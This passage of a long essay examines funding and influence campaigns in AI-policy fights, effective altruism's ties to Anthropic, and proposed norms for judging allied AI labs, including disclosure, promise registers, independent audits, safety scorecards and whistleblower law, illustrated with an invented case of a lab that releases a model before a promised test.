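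Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, by Philip Dowdell, later came closer to showing payment by following the links in influencers' posts. The links sent readers briefly through a tracking address at mycreator.studio, which contained codes for the influencer and the campaign, before they reached the article. Some links then led to pages whose web addresses listed "urban_legend" as the source of the visit. Urban Legend is a marketing company whose terms promise influencers a fee for results such as clicks.

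Dowdell found more than 8,000 posts that used this route, most unrelated to AI, and at least two dozen campaigns about AI. The articles they promoted included attacks on "AI doomers", complaints that Anthropic and OpenAI were woke, and defenses of selling Nvidia's chips to China. Three took a cautious view of AI.

The tracking codes are good evidence that Urban Legend ran these campaigns, and its terms make it likely that more than 80 influencers were paid. The codes don't show who hired the company. One post was labeled as an ad and named Build American AI, a group connected to Brockman and to the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. For the other posts, Model Republic had to infer the client from the articles' content and authors. Urban Legend declined to comment.

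The strongest evidence is a company filing in Utah. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, reported that it lists three directors of Innovation Council Action, a group that campaigns against AI regulation. Two are senior executives at Craft Ventures, the firm that Trump's adviser David Sacks founded. Craft replied that it was not involved in the group and that employees may serve on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. The filing establishes a tie between the group and Sacks's firm, but it does not show that Sacks funds or directs the group. Sacks's allies would find a similar tie between METR and Anthropic damning. Innovation Council Action had promised to spend $100 million on the midterms, but Hashim found no sign that the money had appeared.

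Both sides were well funded. Leading the Future, the main political committee against AI regulation, started with more than $100 million but reported no new donations in the third quarter (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). By Gage's count, groups on its side spent $27.9 million on the midterms, while AI safety and populist groups spent $44.4 million. The second figure combines two separate factions, so it doesn't show how much the AI safety community spent on its own.

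Wang could use an old forum account, Encode's published list of supporters and a research institute's page about its funding, while Model Republic had to decode web links because the groups it was studying disclose so little. Judging the two sides by how many connections reporters have found therefore tends to make the side that publishes more look worse.

### How EA organizations replied

Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, treated the attention from the White House's attacks as an opportunity. He told AFP that people were curious about the movement and that its ideas were "just strange enough" for others to misunderstand them in good faith. He also accepted some of the blame for the misunderstanding, saying the movement could explain its ideas better.

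Robinson also said it would be false to equate EA with AI safety, since global health had received much more of the movement's money for years. This is consistent with Stephen McAleese's count of Open Philanthropy's grants, in which AI safety received about an eighth of the money. Before the resignation, Compact's *misanthropic altruism* had reported that six EA-aligned grantmakers gave away $1.25 billion in 2025, but far from all of that money went to AI. AI's share could become much larger once Anthropic's staff begin to donate.

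Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs the donation platform Giving What We Can, said it was good that EA had no leader, even if its story sometimes went untold. That partly answers the charge of central planning, but a movement without a leader can still have a dominant funder. In their comments to eNCA, both men responded well to the insults but did not answer Bordelon's earlier question. Neither addressed the influence of Coefficient Giving or its donors' interest in Anthropic.

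### Critics who want EA to break with the companies

Ten days after that report, Connor Williams (2026) made nearly the opposite complaint in an AI Frontiers article, *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*. He argued that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future over to AI, and that humanists should lead instead. Dan Hendrycks had argued in the same magazine that utilitarians at AI companies, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it.

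Sacks and Williams start from some of the same facts, such as EA's closeness to Anthropic. Sacks infers that the movement and the company are working together to restrict everyone else, while Williams infers that the movement will never restrict the company. The politics of that autumn don't show which of them is right, because Amodei also supported the slowdown that many effective altruists supported. A better test would be how EA's funders respond to a policy Anthropic opposes, such as a general halt to building more powerful models. If they finance serious campaigns for a halt, Williams is probably wrong. Elmore says they refuse to, but one rejected group is too little evidence to judge by.

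His charge about handing over the future to AI is about what people value, so it needs a different kind of evidence. A few quotations would show that some effective altruists would welcome AI as humanity's successor, but only a survey could show whether the view is common, or more common among those who work at the labs.

Wang's method would make Williams himself look like part of the EA campaign. Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, which publishes AI Frontiers, received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022.

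Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to write from inside the field of existential risk, has opposed effective altruism (EA) for much longer. In a 2021 essay for Aeon, Torres argued that longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a leading moral priority, is dangerous. Torres wrote that people who care above all about trillions of possible future lives can come to see almost any present suffering as minor by comparison. In 2024, Torres and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru grouped EA and rationalism with five other schools of thought under the acronym TESCREAL and traced them to twentieth-century eugenics, while other opponents have accused EA of being woke.

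Many effective altruists consider Torres hostile and unfair, and some have stopped answering. Their reaction is partly justified in one recurring dispute, over a passage Torres has often quoted from a 2013 dissertation by Nick Beckstead, who later ran Bankman-Fried's grantmaking foundation. Beckstead wrote that saving a life in a rich country might be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because rich countries have more innovation and more productive workers. The passage is real, so effective altruists can't answer it by pointing to Torres's opinion of EA, and people who find the reasoning ugly are entitled to say so. But it is misleading as a description of what effective altruists do, since the movement's best-known health charities work in some of the world's poorest countries.

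### When a critic's motive matters

Coxon's description of how people inside Anthropic think is testimony, so his motives matter. Reports of how long he worked there range from six weeks to four months, and he may have arrived already convinced that AI was dangerous. Both are fair reasons to give his account less weight. Hubinger's agreement is stronger evidence on the same point because he had worked at Anthropic for years and, less than three months before the company sold shares to the public, admitted something it might have preferred to keep quiet.

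Motive also matters when a critic chooses which true facts to present. Suppose 2% of any large foundation's grants would look terrible in a headline. An opponent who reads 400 of them should expect to find eight. Readers of an article that accurately describes five such grants would then learn almost nothing about whether the foundation is worse than others, although each of the five may still need an explanation. The same caution applies to a list of EA ties, a collection of ugly quotations, or a set of hostile posts that someone searched for.

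A reporter's background matters far less when the evidence is a document. Shakeel Hashim, who reported the Utah filing, used to work for the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder. Sacks's supporters could fairly ask what Hashim chose not to investigate, but the two names are in a public record regardless of his background. Likewise, an effective altruist who thought Bordelon was biased still had to accept the RAND email, because RAND's spokesperson confirmed its contents.

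An argument can be judged without trusting the person who makes it. David Sacks calls the proposed AI rules "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would use them to shut out competitors. People in AI safety may be tempted to ignore him because he is a venture capitalist with an interest in light regulation. But Raji made much the same argument in 2023 from the opposite political direction, and Levine addressed its substance, answering that the rules would exempt small companies because their models aren't dangerous enough.

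If a license cost $5 million a year, a lab that spends $5 billion would pay 0.1% of its budget. Levine is right that a start-up with a small model would pay nothing. But Raji and Sacks are right about a challenger with $100 million that is trying to build its first model large enough to need a license, because it would lose 5% of its budget. How much the rules would protect the leading labs depends on where Congress sets the threshold and what it requires above it, which can't be worked out from Sacks's or Moskovitz's investments.

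## Norms for judging allied organizations

Members of the AI safety community have proposed many rules for handling criticism of an ally, usually after a dispute went badly. Hardly anyone has tested these rules on AI organizations. The evidence comes mostly from medicine, auditing and psychology experiments, and it supports disclosure, the most popular rule, less than its advocates might expect.

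### Disclosing ties and cutting them

Many people think anyone who defends, funds or grades a lab should disclose their shares in it, their grants from its backers and their close relationships with its staff. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observed in *The Limits of Transparency* that almost every policy on conflicts of interest relies at least partly on disclosure. Disclosure is meant to work because readers who know about a person's conflict will discount what that person says.

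Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, used jars of coins to test how disclosing a conflict of interest affects advice. Participants guessed what a jar was worth after a brief look from a distance, with help from an adviser who had seen it close up. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. These advisers suggested about $20 on average when participants didn't know about the incentive, and about $24 when they did. Participants' guesses rose from about $17 to about $18. They discounted the advice more after the disclosure, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

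Cain and colleagues thought that advisers who had disclosed a conflict of interest exaggerated because they felt freer to do so and because they expected people to discount their advice. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found support for both explanations. Other researchers have had better results with disclosure, but *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argued that it works best in experiments that make the adviser's deliberate lying unrealistically obvious. Most people who defend Anthropic believe what they write, so the less encouraging experiments are probably the better guide.

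A forum differs from the coin-jar experiment because other readers can answer a biased comment. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy concluded that forcing advisers to disclose conflicts of interest may be unnecessary when they compete for clients, and commenters in a busy thread compete a little in the same way. But other commenters can't compete with insiders when only insiders know the facts.

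Disclosure also takes away some of people's privacy, often including a partner's, and gives their opponents material to use against them. It is still worth having, but mainly as a way to decide who should stay out of a decision. For example, a grantmaker married to a lab's president can tell colleagues what she knows about the lab and then leave the room before they decide.

Don Moore, one of the coin-jar researchers, likewise said in *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy* that people should focus more on eliminating conflicts of interest than on disclosing them. For AI safety, this would mean separating donors from grantmakers. Anthropic's employees could give to a common fund and choose a broad cause, while grantmakers with no shares in the company chose the recipients and never learned who had given what. Grants lasting several years would also help, because an evaluator who published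 a harsh report wouldn't have to ask for more money soon afterward.

There is little evidence that firewalls work. METR, which refuses money from AI companies and their executives, later contradicted Anthropic about Anthropic's own models, but that is one case, and METR may have already hired independent-minded people. A firewall also can't stop grantmakers from guessing what donors would like. And if thousands of employees give through the same few funds, a handful of managers with similar views will decide which critics get paid. Letting donors choose among many funds, and limiting how much of a watchdog's budget any one fund can provide, would reduce this problem but create more paperwork.

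### Answering the claims before the tone

Half the comments in the 2020 thread on Karen Hao's article were about journalists. A rule would have made this harder by requiring whoever starts a thread about a critical article to list its factual claims, with the evidence for each. Commenters would then have to answer those claims before discussing the author's motives or style.

No one seems to have tested this rule in an experiment. The best indirect support is Kunda's point that people judge more carefully when they expect from the start that they will have to justify their judgments. A list at the top of the thread would set that expectation. Following the rule can also show that a hostile critic is right. Andy Masley's post about Hao's book had an unfair title, but readers who went straight to his arithmetic could see that he had found a real error in the book.

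Making a list takes an hour or two, and it can leave out an article's main argument when that argument depends on how the facts fit together. Hao's main charge was that OpenAI had drifted from its ideals, which no single item would have captured. The list therefore needs a line for the article's overall conclusion, separate from the individual facts.

### Imagining that a rival had done it

Asking "What would we say if a rival lab had done this?" takes the least effort of these norms and has some of the best evidence behind it. In 1984, the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies of whether it deters murder, one on each side. People normally find the study they agree with more convincing, and telling participants to be as objective as possible did not reduce this bias. It largely disappeared when the researchers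 told participants to ask, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had supported the other side.

That instruction is nearly identical to the swap between labs, though the students were reading about strangers' research and had no friends or shares at stake. The swap should apply to the weight of the evidence, not the final verdict. It is easy to misuse. A defender who answers every charge with "the others are worse" is misusing it, because the question is whether the same evidence would be good enough against the others.

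### Deadlines and anonymous sources

A right of reply means the critic shows the organization the charges before publishing. Omega did this for Redwood, and Karnofsky did it for the Singularity Institute. This catches errors with little effort. But an organization can use the time to look for the source, call a lawyer or stall, so the critic needs to set a deadline.

People have argued over how long critics should wait for an organization to respond before publishing. In September 2023, Ben Pace of Lightcone published a long account of how Nonlinear, a small charity with EA ties, had allegedly mistreated former employees. Nonlinear had asked for another week to gather its evidence and had threatened a libel suit if he published the draft as it stood. Pace went ahead, partly because he feared for his sources. Nonlinear released its documents three months later, after many readers had made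 up their minds.

A reasonable default might be to warn the organization and give it five working days to reply before publishing, with one extension for a stated reason such as a death in the family. The extension would have covered Max Tegmark's situation in 2022. After the deadline, the critic publishes and adds any later reply when it comes. The critic should be free to publish without warning if the warning would endanger a source.

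Anonymous critics need different rules. The 2023 argument about Omega produced the suggestion that a few trusted people check a critic's credentials and interests without naming the critic. Critics could also mark which of their claims rest on public documents and which on their word alone. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that helps people inside AI companies, runs a service along these lines. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, describe how it lets an insider put questions anonymously to independent experts whom the two sides choose together, without revealing confidential information. (Koch founded the initiative.)

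The intermediary who checks a critic's story is the weak point. The field is so small that a person qualified to do this may well have lived with someone the critic is accusing. A lab's lawyers can also subpoena the intermediary, as OpenAI's lawyers did to nonprofits in 2025.

### Keeping a record of promises

The dispute over Anthropic's supposed promise not to push the frontier dragged on because nobody had written down what the company promised, when, or what would count as breaking it. A public register could do that. An entry for the company's current safety policy might read:

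- **Promise:** publish a Risk Report every three to six months.
- **Made:** February 24, 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy.
- **Broken if:** more than six months pass between reports.

For spoken promises, the register would include the speaker's name, and its maintainers would ask the company to confirm or correct the wording within, say, a month. If someone had done this in 2022, Anthropic would have had to endorse the promise, tell its admirers that they had misunderstood, or refuse to answer. Even a refusal would have been useful to someone about to take a job there.

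California now gives some written promises legal force. SB 53, whose full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large AI companies to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. Only the state's attorney general can sue a company for breaking its own framework or making a materially misleading statement about complying with it, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation.

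The law lets companies change the promise and gives them 30 days to publish a material change and the reason for it. A lab could therefore drop a test on September 1, release a model on September 2 and tell the public on October 1. The law also gives lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. This is the main drawback of any register, because a company that expects people to hold it to its promises will make fewer of them. On balance that seems acceptable, because people who relied on Anthropic's old pledge would have been better off with a weaker one they understood.

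### Paying people to find fault

Companies can pay outsiders to review their work, as Anthropic's current safety policy sometimes requires. But a reviewer who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Economists led by Esther Duflo measured this problem and tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less.

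The Gujarat result is probably the strongest evidence for any norm here. It suggests that who picks and pays the reviewer matters more than how eminent the reviewer is. The result may not carry over fully, since measuring smoke is much easier than judging whether an AI model could help automate research. A draft federal bill from Rep. Obernolte's office, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), has a section on audits by independent verification organizations. Based on the Gujarat result, the first thing to check is who would choose those organizations.

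Prizes for criticism attract people with time to study public analysis. The 2022 contest for criticism of EA drew more than 300 entries, and its top prizes went to work on GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model and to a review of a well-known forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. This work was valuable, but it all concerned public analysis. The judges announced the winners about six weeks before FTX collapsed. An employee who had seen misconduct could hardly have entered, because the details would have revealed their identity.

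In an adversarial collaboration, two people who disagree design a test together and agree beforehand what each result would mean. The Forecasting Research Institute tried something similar in 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics. After about eight weeks of discussion, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' was still about 0.1%. The method helped show that they disagreed mostly about what would happen over the long run. It might do better on a narrower question, such as whether a lab's published test results support its claim that a model is safe. But both the critic and the organization must be willing to spend weeks on it, and in the worst disputes usually neither is.

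### Grading the labs

People without time to read AI companies' safety policies can consult a scorecard. The best known comes from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which asks a panel of academics and governance experts to grade the companies. The grades cover six categories, from risk assessment to information sharing, and are based on public data and what the companies provide, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. Only five of the eight companies answered the survey for the previous edition, Fortune (2025) reported.

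In July 2026, a panel of reviewers gave Anthropic a C+, the highest grade, and gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each. It failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. That finding is more useful than the grades because anyone can check it against the companies' old policies.

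The overall letter grades in the AI Safety Index can obscure how companies compare. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the underlying scores as 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. On the usual American scale, a C+ starts at 2.3 and a B− at 2.7, so OpenAI seems to have missed a C+, Anthropic's grade, by 0.02 points, and Anthropic a B− by 0.04. An average can also mask a low grade in one category. If all six categories counted equally, a company with five Bs and a D would score 2.67, even if the D were for its plan to control superhuman AI. In the previous edition, every company got a D or an F in that category. The same July report put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic on risk assessment, even though Anthropic ranked higher overall.

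The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has its own conflicts of interest. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes FLI as an independent nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, a mission that gives it a reason to judge the industry harshly. FLI co-founder Jaan Tallinn invested early in Anthropic, and Elon Musk, an early FLI donor, owns xAI. The F for xAI is good evidence that Musk's past donation doesn't help the company's rating now. Anthropic's first place is harder to interpret. SaferAI also ranks Anthropic first, but Tallinn is SaferAI's main funder, so the two scorecards don't fully confirm each other. A rating from a group with no ties to any lab, or with ties to a rival of Anthropic, would be stronger evidence.

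A lab can also raise its grade on a scorecard by answering a survey or publishing a policy, neither of which makes its models safer. Scorecards are most useful as a list of questions to ask.

### Whistleblower law in 2026

None of these norms helps much if the people who know the facts can't safely reveal them. Ganz and Koch write that whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. These figures closely match a 2016 survey of fraud examiners, but that survey counted tips from anyone, and only about half of them came from employees. The survey also covered only frauds that were detected, so it shows that tips matter but not how many more of them a better law would produce.

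| | California's SB 53 | Proposed federal act | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Still a bill in August 2026 | Covers reports about the AI Act since August 2026 |
| Who has protection | Employees whose job involves the risk of serious safety incidents | Employees, former employees and contractors | Employees, contractors and suppliers |
| What they can report | A catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law's transparency rules | A "substantial and specific" danger, or a breach of federal law | A breach of the AI Act |

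Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes California's law as the first of its kind in the country. The law forbids AI companies to stop these employees from reporting to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, or to punish them for doing so. Large companies must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

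The law has wide gaps. A danger counts as catastrophic only if it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Late amendments removed protection for contractors and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The law covers only disclosures to officials and colleagues, so it does not protect people who talk to reporters and would not have covered Jacob Coxon's posts on X, although Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* credits it with banning agreements that stop employees from speaking publicly.

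An ordinary engineer can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers any employee who reports a violation of law. A company that ignores its own safety framework now violates SB 53, so the general law covers reports of that too. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* points out that the general law doesn't cover serious dangers that break no rule, and SB 53 partly fills that gap.

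In May 2025, senators from both parties introduced a stronger bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025). In June 2026, two of them proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) praise the bill for covering grave dangers that are still legal, but note that it cancels a gag agreement only after someone has spoken. A researcher still deciding whether to speak may not know that the agreement is void. Federal securities rules already go further and make it an offense merely to impose such an agreement, and one company paid $18 million for doing so.

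The bill also doesn't mention equity. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% of it in equity, so an employee might fear losing roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year. The bill leaves out people like METR's staff, too. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) explain in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that an evaluator who tests a lab's model usually works for a separate organization, so the lab is not their employer and could retaliate by ending the evaluator's access.

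Experts who want stronger laws haven't settled how far protection should go. Ganz and Koch advise against protecting public disclosure in the United States because such protection has no precedent there. In the same month, both signed Gitau's analysis, which proposes protecting such disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent.

In Europe, protection against retaliation has covered reports of AI Act violations since August 2, 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. However, the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu warns that some countries may be slow to apply it. The EU's AI Office has its own whistleblower tool for people who work with AI providers. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* says that these channels don't replace national regulators, so an insider must first work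 out which authority is responsible.

### An invented case

Suppose that Larkspur, a lab with many friends in the AI safety community, has published a framework promising that outside testers will spend two weeks checking whether each new model can help with biological weapons before it is released. Larkspur releases a model on August 20. On September 14, a newspaper, the Courier, reports that Larkspur skipped the test. The Courier had given Larkspur five working days to reply, and Larkspur declined to comment.

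Someone starts a forum thread with a list of the claims.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Larkspur promised the test | Its own framework |
| It released the model without the test | Two unnamed employees and a screenshot of a release checklist |
| An executive waived the test to beat a rival | One unnamed employee |
| Larkspur is reckless | The reporter's opinion |

The first claim is true, and anyone can check it in a minute, so the thread is mostly about the second. People disclose their ties before they argue about it. Larkspur's most energetic defender owns $400,000 of its shares, and the reporter's husband works for Quarry, a rival lab. These ties don't affect the screenshot, but they are reasons to be careful with the third claim, which depends on what one person said and how the reporter heard it.

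Next, readers set a prior. According to a register of promises, Larkspur has missed 3 of its last 20, so they start with a 15% chance that it missed this one. They judge that an article with this much evidence would have a 40% chance of appearing if the claim were true and a 5% chance if it were false. This multiplies the odds by eight and raises the probability to 59%.

The shareholder thinks a factor of eight is far too high because the sources are anonymous. He would only double the odds, which gives 26%. Another user then asks what he would say if the lab were Quarry. A year earlier, the shareholder had called claims from two unnamed Quarry employees "pretty damning" without any screenshot, and he now accepts the factor of eight.

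The forum's users ask Larkspur for the dates of the test. On September 21 it replies that it "tested the model extensively throughout development" but gives no dates. A lab that had finished the test on time would probably give them. If a lab that kept its promise had a 15% chance of answering this evasively, and a lab that broke it had a 60% chance, the reply raises the odds that Larkspur broke its promise by another factor of four.

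| | Before | After the article | After the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkspur | 15% | 59% | 85% |
| Larkspur, in the shareholder's first view | 15% | 26% | 59% |
| Quarry, on the same evidence | 40% | 84% | 96% |

If Quarry had missed 8 of its last 20 promises, as in the last row, it would look guiltier at every stage, but only because of its record.

A funder was about to give Larkspur's safety team $2 million. The grantmaker in charge is engaged to a Larkspur employee, so a colleague takes over. She thinks the grant would lose a quarter of its value, $500,000, if the lab ignores its own tests, and that a month's delay would cost the project about $100,000. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a broken promise is above 20%. She postpones the grant and asks for the dates. The shareholder's original 26% was already above that threshold, so most of the argument about the Courier's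 reliability made no difference to her decision.

A job board wrote its rule before any of this happened. Above 50%, it adds a warning to a lab's listings, and above 80% it removes all but the safety and security jobs. Larkspur gets a warning after the article and loses most of its listings a week later. Quarry would have lost most of its listings immediately. Larkspur's friends can't complain about the rule, but they could reasonably ask whether 20 old promises are enough to set a prior.

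Larkspur has offered an applicant a job training models, and the offer expires on Friday. She asks the hiring manager when the outside test began and whether people who leave must promise not to criticize the company. He can't discuss the test, but he sends her a standard exit agreement with no such clause. She had chosen Larkspur over a better-paid job mainly because she thought it tested its models carefully, so she turns down the offer. Someone who wanted the job for other reasons could accept it on the same evidence.

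In October, the testing company confirms that it began work on August 27, a week after the release. Larkspur had broken its promise, but the Courier was wrong to say it had skipped the test altogether, and the paper prints a correction. No one finds out whether an executive wanted to beat a rival, and people who had assumed so should say they don't know. If SB 53 applies to Larkspur, the attorney general could seek up to $1 million for the late test, and perhaps as much again for the evasive reply if it was materially misleading. The first penalty would be 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

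### Objections

These norms could easily make criticism harder. An employee who has to list her claims, disclose her friendships, find someone to vouch for her and give her employer a week's warning may decide to say nothing. Opponents who might have complained about her tone could also avoid the substance of her criticism by complaining that she gave the lab only three days. The duties should therefore fall mainly on whoever has more power and information, which is nearly always the organization. A critic who ignores every norm but produces a genuine document still deserves an answer about the document. Ganz and Koch similarly think the law should protect whistleblowers whatever their motives.

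Bad-faith critics could exploit the rule about answering every claim. If a charge takes ten minutes to write and two hours to answer, a critic who spends five hours writing 30 charges creates 60 hours of work. An organization could reasonably ask such a critic to pick the three strongest, answer those in full, and let readers judge the rest by how those three turn out. But the organization's friends will be tempted to call every long list an attack, so someone without ties to either side should decide when the limit applies.

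The norms may be most likely to fail by becoming rituals, because this happens even when everyone follows them. People paste the same disclosure under every post, companies publish frameworks that no plausible conduct could breach, and members of a movement that has held a criticism contest feel it has been criticized enough. A funder or forum could guard against this by naming, once a year, a decision that each norm changed, such as a grant that a different person judged because of a recusal. Some norms work by deterrence, so there would be no such decision to name. But if a funder has required disclosures for three years and nobody has ever stepped aside because of one, the requirement is probably a formality.
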